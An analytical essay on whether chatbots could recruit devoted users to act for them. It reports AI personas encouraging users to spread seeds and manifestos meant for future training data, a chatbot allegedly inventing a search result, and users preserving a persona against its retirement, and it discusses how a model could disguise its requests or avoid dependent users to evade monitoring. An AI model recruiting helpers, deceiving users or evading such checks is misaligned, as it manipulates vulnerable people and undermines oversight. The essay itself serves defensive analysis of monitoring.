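The Gavalas case is much weaker evidence that Gemini was pursuing a goal. No robot was waiting in a truck, and nothing Gavalas did at the storage facility could have helped Gemini. When he sent a photograph of a car's number plate, the chatbot allegedly made up a database search and its result. It seems to have been continuing a story involving them both. A system that did have a goal could have asked an equally obedient person for something useful.

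### Personas on Reddit and the return of GPT-4o

Some users have worked for a chatbot for weeks without any violence. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes looking through hundreds of online accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners typically believed they had awakened an AI. Most cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they became common around the start of April 2025. The chatbot took on a fairly stable persona with a name, and its messages often featured spirals and talk of its own consciousness. The user then began to post on its behalf.

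Users spread prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They saved files that could restore their chatbot's persona on another company's model. They set up forums, campaigned for AI rights and published long manifestos, some meant to end up in the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to such a project.

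In the comments, Lopez reported recording 115 cases and guessed the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. At CivAI's rate, about 600 people would have a project if the low guess is right. The count comes from one person reading public posts, so it shows that such users exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

These users fit the definition of a lieutenant better than Chail, since many acted knowingly, repeatedly and out of affection. But they supplied little beyond a Reddit account and some copying and pasting, which the chatbots needed because they couldn't post from an ordinary chat window. An AI agent with a browser could now do nearly all of this alone. A commenter later noticed a post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, signed with the alchemical symbol for fire that many of the personas used.

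It is unclear whether the personas wanted anything. Users often started with a seed someone else had written, so they had asked for the persona. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, about half worked. Lopez thinks the behaviour most likely emerged largely without a plan, as a parasite can spread without intending to, but takes seriously the possibility that some personas acted deliberately.

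One commenter objected that the users were simply being kind, and that people who believed a conscious being was in trouble would naturally post strange text for it. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of the explanation, but thought the AI had also encouraged users' sense of their own importance. An AI could use either motive to recruit helpers.

According to Lopez, users also campaigned for GPT-4o's return after OpenAI retired it on 7 August 2025, and the company brought it back within days. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the reaction surprised some OpenAI researchers, and that the model hadn't been trying to build a following.

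The campaign got a company to reverse a decision, which neither Lemoine nor his lawyer managed to do. It relied on many people each doing something small and legal, some of whom presumably just preferred the old product. An AI with many mildly attached users might therefore have more influence over its own maker than one with a single devoted user, but such a crowd couldn't help with anything secret.

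### Why devoted users may make poor lieutenants

Few of these people could get into the places that mattered. The Ministry of Defence Police rejected Chail, and he withdrew or abandoned his applications to the armed forces. Gavalas's job at his family's debt relief business gave him no special access to an airport, and he quit in late September. Other human forums quickly shut down many of the posts that Lopez's users made for their personas. Truth Terminal's creator did control a fortune, but he set the terms himself.

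They were also conspicuous. Minutes before his arrest, Chail sent a video announcing his plan to his sister and about thirty other people. Lemoine gave interviews. Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times, according to the complaint, though no human reviewed the exchanges. In the calculation above, a loyal helper has only a 2% chance of giving the plan away. That looks far too low for people like these, even though none of them meant to betray the chatbot.

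Their judgement was often poor, sometimes because they were ill. A person who believes in a robot in a truck can't tell the AI that there is no robot. Mona's baristas did better on the eggs partly because they had no faith in Mona. One commenter on Lopez's post said that from April to late June they had grandiose delusions, little appetite and a feeling that the AI was connected directly to their brain. Another reader replied that this sounded like mania and urged them to see a psychologist. An AI that relied on someone in that condition would have a very energetic helper whose reports were very unreliable.

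These attachments also tended to be short. Chail knew Sarai for 23 days, and Gavalas died about seven weeks after he activated the more advanced version of Gemini. Lopez found that the attachments often ended when the chatbot told too blatant a lie, and that the phenomenon subsided after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A company can also change or withdraw a model overnight, which could leave a loyal helper without the AI they served. The saved files reduce that problem, and the same commenter reported restoring one persona on models from several companies.

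This evidence is seriously biased, because a discreet helper who did what an AI asked would be unlikely to appear in a court record or on Reddit. The known cases may be the incompetent ones. Lopez's users included successful developers, some of whom presumably had access to systems that other people rely on. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would need only a handful of capable devotees.

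To find that handful, an AI would have to compare many users and remember which were useful, but most chatbot conversations are separate from one another. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez rejected the word "cult" for the Reddit personas because the AI systems weren't coordinating. That could change, since some agents in AISI's July tests already used what earlier ones had left behind.

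A capable AI might also start with someone who already has the right job and then try to win their loyalty. That person might hold a security pass, have no history of devotion to chatbots, and send the AI only a few messages a week.

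## What monitoring heavy users for dependence would catch

A list of a chatbot's heaviest users would miss an insider who sends it only a few messages a week, and most people on the list wouldn't want to serve the chatbot. The provider can count hours and messages exactly, but it can't tell from those counts whether someone is acting for an AI.

Heavy users spend a lot of time with the chatbot, but a programmer might use it for eight hours a day and feel nothing for it. Attachment is an emotional bond, which a user who chats for ten minutes at bedtime could have. Even users who are badly dependent, and can't easily cut back, may do nothing but talk. People who do carry out an AI's instructions may be neither attached nor dependent, like Mona's baristas, who worked for wages.

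A provider has to infer attachment and dependence from what users write. It usually can't see what they do after they close the app.

### Asking users about dependence

Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one that scores emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. They separately measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life.

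A newer scale, in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), includes the statement "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI." It also covers guilt about neglecting the AI and a wish to soothe its negative emotions. These feelings may be better signs of a future lieutenant than dependence is, because someone who feels guilty about neglecting a chatbot might want to do something for it rather than just get something from it.

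Questionnaires and people's own descriptions don't always agree. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who called themselves dependent on AI with those who didn't. When asked whether they always needed chatbots to be available, the self-described dependent group had a median score of 2.5 out of 5, against 1 for the others. A test that flagged only people who agreed that they always needed chatbots available would have missed most of that group. They may have used "dependent" to mean something milder, such as turning to a chatbot for every essay.

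*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that attachment often accompanied dependence as conversations became more intimate. Users who had grown used to a certain kind of affection could be upset when the AI's behaviour changed. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. That is a reason to worry about the participant, but it doesn't suggest they would carry out tasks for the AI.

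### What hours of use predict

In a joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the trial. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, for nine groups in all.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for dependence, 0.04 for problematic use and 0.03 for loneliness. If 0.10 means points per extra daily minute, another ten minutes a day would go with one more point of dependence. But participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and few used the chatbot for long enough to test that prediction. Dependence after the first week also strongly predicted dependence at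 the end, with each extra point going with about 0.76 of a point more.

The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let people choose how long to talk. Talking for longer may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

The trial's heaviest participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day uses it 13 times as much, so the trial is weak evidence about the people a provider would worry about most.

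After controlling for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Monitoring only for intimate conversations could therefore miss people who had come to rely on the chatbot for practical help.

In a companion study of real users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to label more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and possible dependence. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had ranked among its top 1,000 users on at least one day.

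Even among heavy users, most people triggered most of the classifiers for signs of dependence rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A provider that assumed its heaviest users were dependent would be wrong about most of them. Most users' rates stayed level or fell over time, but a small group's rose. A rising rate might be a better warning than a high total, since it would at least distinguish a new attachment from a settled habit.

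Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey replies. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. All this data comes from late 2024, when the models and people's habits were different.

Newer studies suggest that attachment can help some people and harm others. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review, describes a survey in which frequent users were more attached to their chatbots. More attached users reported greater well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with AI characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being.

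That study began with 1,182 people, and 439 answered again about a year later. Of those, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether without any provider having to identify them. The 743 who didn't answer might have included many more who had stopped, or the people most absorbed in chatbots.

### How many users look dependent

The most widely quoted figure is from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

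OpenAI's category is emotional reliance, and its example of a concerning pattern is exclusive attachment that harms a user's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. This is close to dependence, but OpenAI's estimate covers only possible signs of it. The company gives no error rate for the estimate and warns that even an accurate test for something rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but on whether ChatGPT's replies were good, not on whether a user was dependent.

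Anthropic's research separates the signs more carefully. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025 on separate scales for attachment, dependency and authority projection (treating the AI's judgement as ranking above one's own). They also looked for evidence that people had acted against their own values after taking the AI's advice. The table combines their results with rates from Anthropic's summary of the work.

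| Sign in a conversation | What it looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Severe attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Severe dependency | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Severe authority projection | The user submits completely to its wisdom | 1 in 3,900 |
| Action against the user's own values | The user sends a message the AI wrote, then regrets it | About 1 in 5,600 |

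These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because they count conversations rather than people. One devoted user might account for 50 conversations in a week. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who sounded desperate on Monday was fine on Tuesday.

Authority projection seems the most relevant sign of dependence. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few were presumably playing a game, but authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to evidence that users had been misled or had acted on the AI's advice.

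The actions were mostly messages to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. The users sent Claude's words to pursue their own relationships, and Claude gained nothing. So even this measure, which counts people who acted on an AI's advice, doesn't show how many acted on its behalf. There seems to be no reliable count of those people, and Lopez's 115 Reddit cases are one of the few attempts to produce one.

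Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a weak test because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", and the severe cases matter most here.

### What the check is worth

If an AI can achieve its goals alone or on its operator's authority, monitoring users for dependence would not limit the AI. It could still protect the users, which is reason enough to do it, since a million people a week may have an unhealthy bond with a single product. But a company shouldn't count this monitoring as a safeguard against its AI.

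Marketplaces and payment firms are better places to look if the AI needs strangers to act for it. A person who delivers a parcel for $25 may never have chatted with the AI, and their chatbot use would not reveal their involvement. A marketplace can screen a client's listings, and a payment firm can see one account paying 20 people in the same town.

Dependence is a more useful warning sign if the AI needs a few loyal people to act for it. People usually have to spend time with a chatbot before they become devoted to it, so its provider might notice their dependence weeks before they act. But most dependent users will never act for an AI, and some people who do will not look dependent. How much this weakens the sign depends on how many people are in each group.

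### A thousand helpers among a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are acting for an AI, and a dependence check flags 1.5 million users, including 900 of the 1,000. The 1.5 million is OpenAI's 0.15% applied to a billion users, but the other numbers are invented. The true number of users acting for an AI could be zero.

In this example, about one in 1,670 flagged users is a helper. The check still narrows the search a lot, because a user picked at random has only a one-in-a-million chance of being one. But at half an hour per flagged user, reviewing them all would occupy about 375 people for a year.

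A second test could look for signs that the AI has asked the user to do something in the world for it. If this test catches 80% of the helpers it examines and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would still flag 720 of the 900 helpers and 14,991 of the 1,499,100 other users. About one flag in 22 would then be right, and four reviewers could get through all the flags in a year.

That result assumes nine in ten helpers look dependent. If only 300 of the 1,000 do, the same two tests find 240 helpers and miss the other 760.

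| Test | Users flagged | Helpers found | Flags that are right | Helpers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, if 900 helpers are dependent | 1,500,000 | 900 | 1 in 1,667 | 100 |
| The same, then the AI's requests | 15,711 | 720 | 1 in 22 | 280 |
| Dependence, if 300 helpers are dependent | 1,500,000 | 300 | 1 in 5,000 | 700 |
| The same, then the AI's requests | 15,237 | 240 | 1 in 63 | 760 |
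| The AI's requests alone, for all users | About 10 million | 800 | 1 in 12,500 | 200 |

It is hard to say whether 900 or 300 is closer to the truth. Most people in the known cases were intensely involved with their chatbot, which supports the higher figure, but discreet helpers would rarely be discovered.

The 1% false alarm rate may also be too low. Chatbots often suggest real-world actions, such as phoning a doctor or going for a walk, and some users enjoy stories in which a character gives them orders. Dependent users probably see more of both. If the second test wrongly flagged 5% of dependent users, only about one flag in 105 would be correct.

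OpenAI's 0.15% is also a weekly figure. Unless the same people appeared every week, the check would flag more than 1.5 million people over a year, which would give reviewers more work.

### Checking what the model asks for

Checking requests alone looks hopeless from the last row of the table, because even 1% of a billion users is ten million people. To match the one in 22 above, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one user in 60,000.

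Such monitoring may be achievable if the test is narrow enough that a provider doesn't have to flag every suggestion to leave the house. The provider could look for a model that asks a user, for its own benefit, to hide their conversations, move money, sign something or copy files to another computer. Few ordinary conversations should contain such requests, though fiction would produce some.

Another advantage of checking the model is that a provider has a billion users but only a few models. If a model tended to recruit people, it would probably do so in many conversations, and reviewers might recognise the pattern after reading a few dozen, without having to find every helper. The provider could also test a model on simulated devoted users before release, without reading anyone's private messages.

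Checking what an AI asks people to do would also cover people who aren't dependent on it. If an AI asked a laboratory technician to let someone into the building, the request would be in the transcript even if the two rarely talked. The same check could apply to an agent's emails and job listings, which monitoring chatbot users would not cover.

Monitoring heavy users for dependence would miss people who volunteer. Some users may decide for themselves what their chatbot needs and offer to do it, so the model might only have to accept. A model could also lead up to a request over several weeks, so that no single message looked suspicious.

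Current safeguards are weak against dependence. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying disempowerment at the user level. OpenAI has begun using safety summaries, which let ChatGPT consider earlier signs of risk, but so far they cover only self-harm and harm to others.

These limits are a good reason to keep some information about users, because a provider might notice a slow build-up only by comparing one person's conversations over several months. But it could look back after a suspicious request instead of starting with everyone who seems lonely. Someone also has to read the flags, which nobody at Google did in the Gavalas case, according to the complaint.

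A model that knew its requests were being checked might disguise them. Monitoring users for dependence wouldn't solve this, because the model could also avoid users who looked dependent.

### Privacy, stigma and users who leave

Both kinds of monitoring require software to read intimate conversations. Phang and colleagues designed their methods so that researchers saw labels or summaries instead of users' conversations, as did Sharma and colleagues. That protects privacy well enough for producing statistics, but a provider that wants to help or stop a particular person has to know which account to act on. Phang and colleagues had already linked their labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time, so turning such labels into a list of dependent users would take little extra work.

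A provider could delete the labels quickly and let staff read a conversation only after the model had made a suspicious request. In the example above, that would expose the conversations of about 15,000 people instead of 1.5 million. The objection would still apply to those 15,000, nearly all of whom would be innocent.

Stigma is a stronger objection to monitoring users than to monitoring the model. Of the 1.5 million people flagged in the example, 1,499,100 are not helping an AI. Many would be lonely or ill, and treating them as security risks could make them less willing to seek help.

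The best response is to treat dependence as a problem for the user, and to require much stronger evidence before suspecting anyone of anything else. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to answer signs of emotional reliance by encouraging contact with other people. It estimates that an October 2025 update cut the rate of replies that fell short of this standard by about 80%. OpenAI has also described a feature that lets users name a trusted person to notify if they may need support, and neither measure requires a list of suspects.

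Some users would leave a provider that monitored them. They could run a model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation, and Lopez's users had already saved files for restoring their chatbot's persona elsewhere. The people most determined to protect their relationship with an AI would have the strongest reason to leave, so the provider might lose track of the people it was trying to find.

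That is a serious drawback, though many dependent users would presumably stay with the product they know. A check limited to the chatbot's requests would give ordinary users less reason to leave than one that rated their feelings. If the chatbot urged a user to move to an unmonitored system, the check could catch that request before the user left.

### A company's best customers

A provider may not want to find dependence, because heavy users are often its keenest customers. OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in its work with MIT, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

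Users' ratings can make this worse. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations more favorably than usual when the conversations could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed favorable when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A company that relied on ratings would therefore get few complaints from users carrying out an imaginary mission.

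Companies also have a legal reason for reluctance, because a company that found its model recruiting users would create evidence against itself. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

OpenAI and Anthropic did publish nearly all of the figures in this section themselves, including some unflattering ones. Lawsuits can also punish a company for failing to look for dependence. But a provider chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold for flagging a user. A small change in the threshold could halve the number of users counted as dependent without helping any of them. An outside auditor with access to the data would be a better safeguard than a company's good intentions.

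### What the law requires

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, doesn't require companies to look for dependence. The law (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for things like customer service. Providers must say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

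From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but has no equivalent requirement for dependence. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and California has already changed it through SB 1119, which became law on 10 September 2026. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide following conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

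The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and replaces them with a longer set of rules. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't apply until 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. This appears to leave six months in which the old duties are gone and most of the new ones don't yet apply.

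By default, children will get at most one hour in a single session and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. Time is easy to measure, but the MIT and OpenAI trial offers little support for choosing two hours. Its participants were about 40 years old on average, and none of them averaged even half an hour a day.

Adam's Law also requires providers to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to be conscious, or telling the child to hide their use of it. Independent auditors will check compliance, but the first audits aren't due until 2029.

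Since November 2025, New York has required companies to look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm among users of all ages (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). A related section requires companies to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). They must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. Neither section mentions dependence.

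A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and covers only minors. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists its 12 banned features, which include flattery and encouraging secrecy or isolation. The law also bars chatbots from using personal or health information from a child's earlier sessions. A check for growing dependence would need this information, and it isn't clear whether the ban would apply to a separate safety system. California's limits on chatbot memory exempt information needed to keep a child safe.

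China comes closest to requiring companies to monitor adults for dependence. Its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. Article 13 requires providers to identify security risks to users promptly and respond, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. That duty could be read to include dependence. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names emotional dependence among the growing risks in the background to the measures.

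Article 19 requires companies to give users an easy way to leave. Companies must also carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age, ideally through federal law. That would make sense as consumer protection, because adults can become dependent too, but it would have all the problems of the calculation above if it were used to find people acting for an AI.

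Adam's Law contains a more useful model for that purpose. It requires providers to stop chatbots from asking children for gifts or purchases that supposedly keep the relationship going. The rule covers what the AI requests, so a company can apply it without deciding whether the user is dependent. It would protect adults only if the provider chose to apply the children's rules to everyone instead of checking ages.
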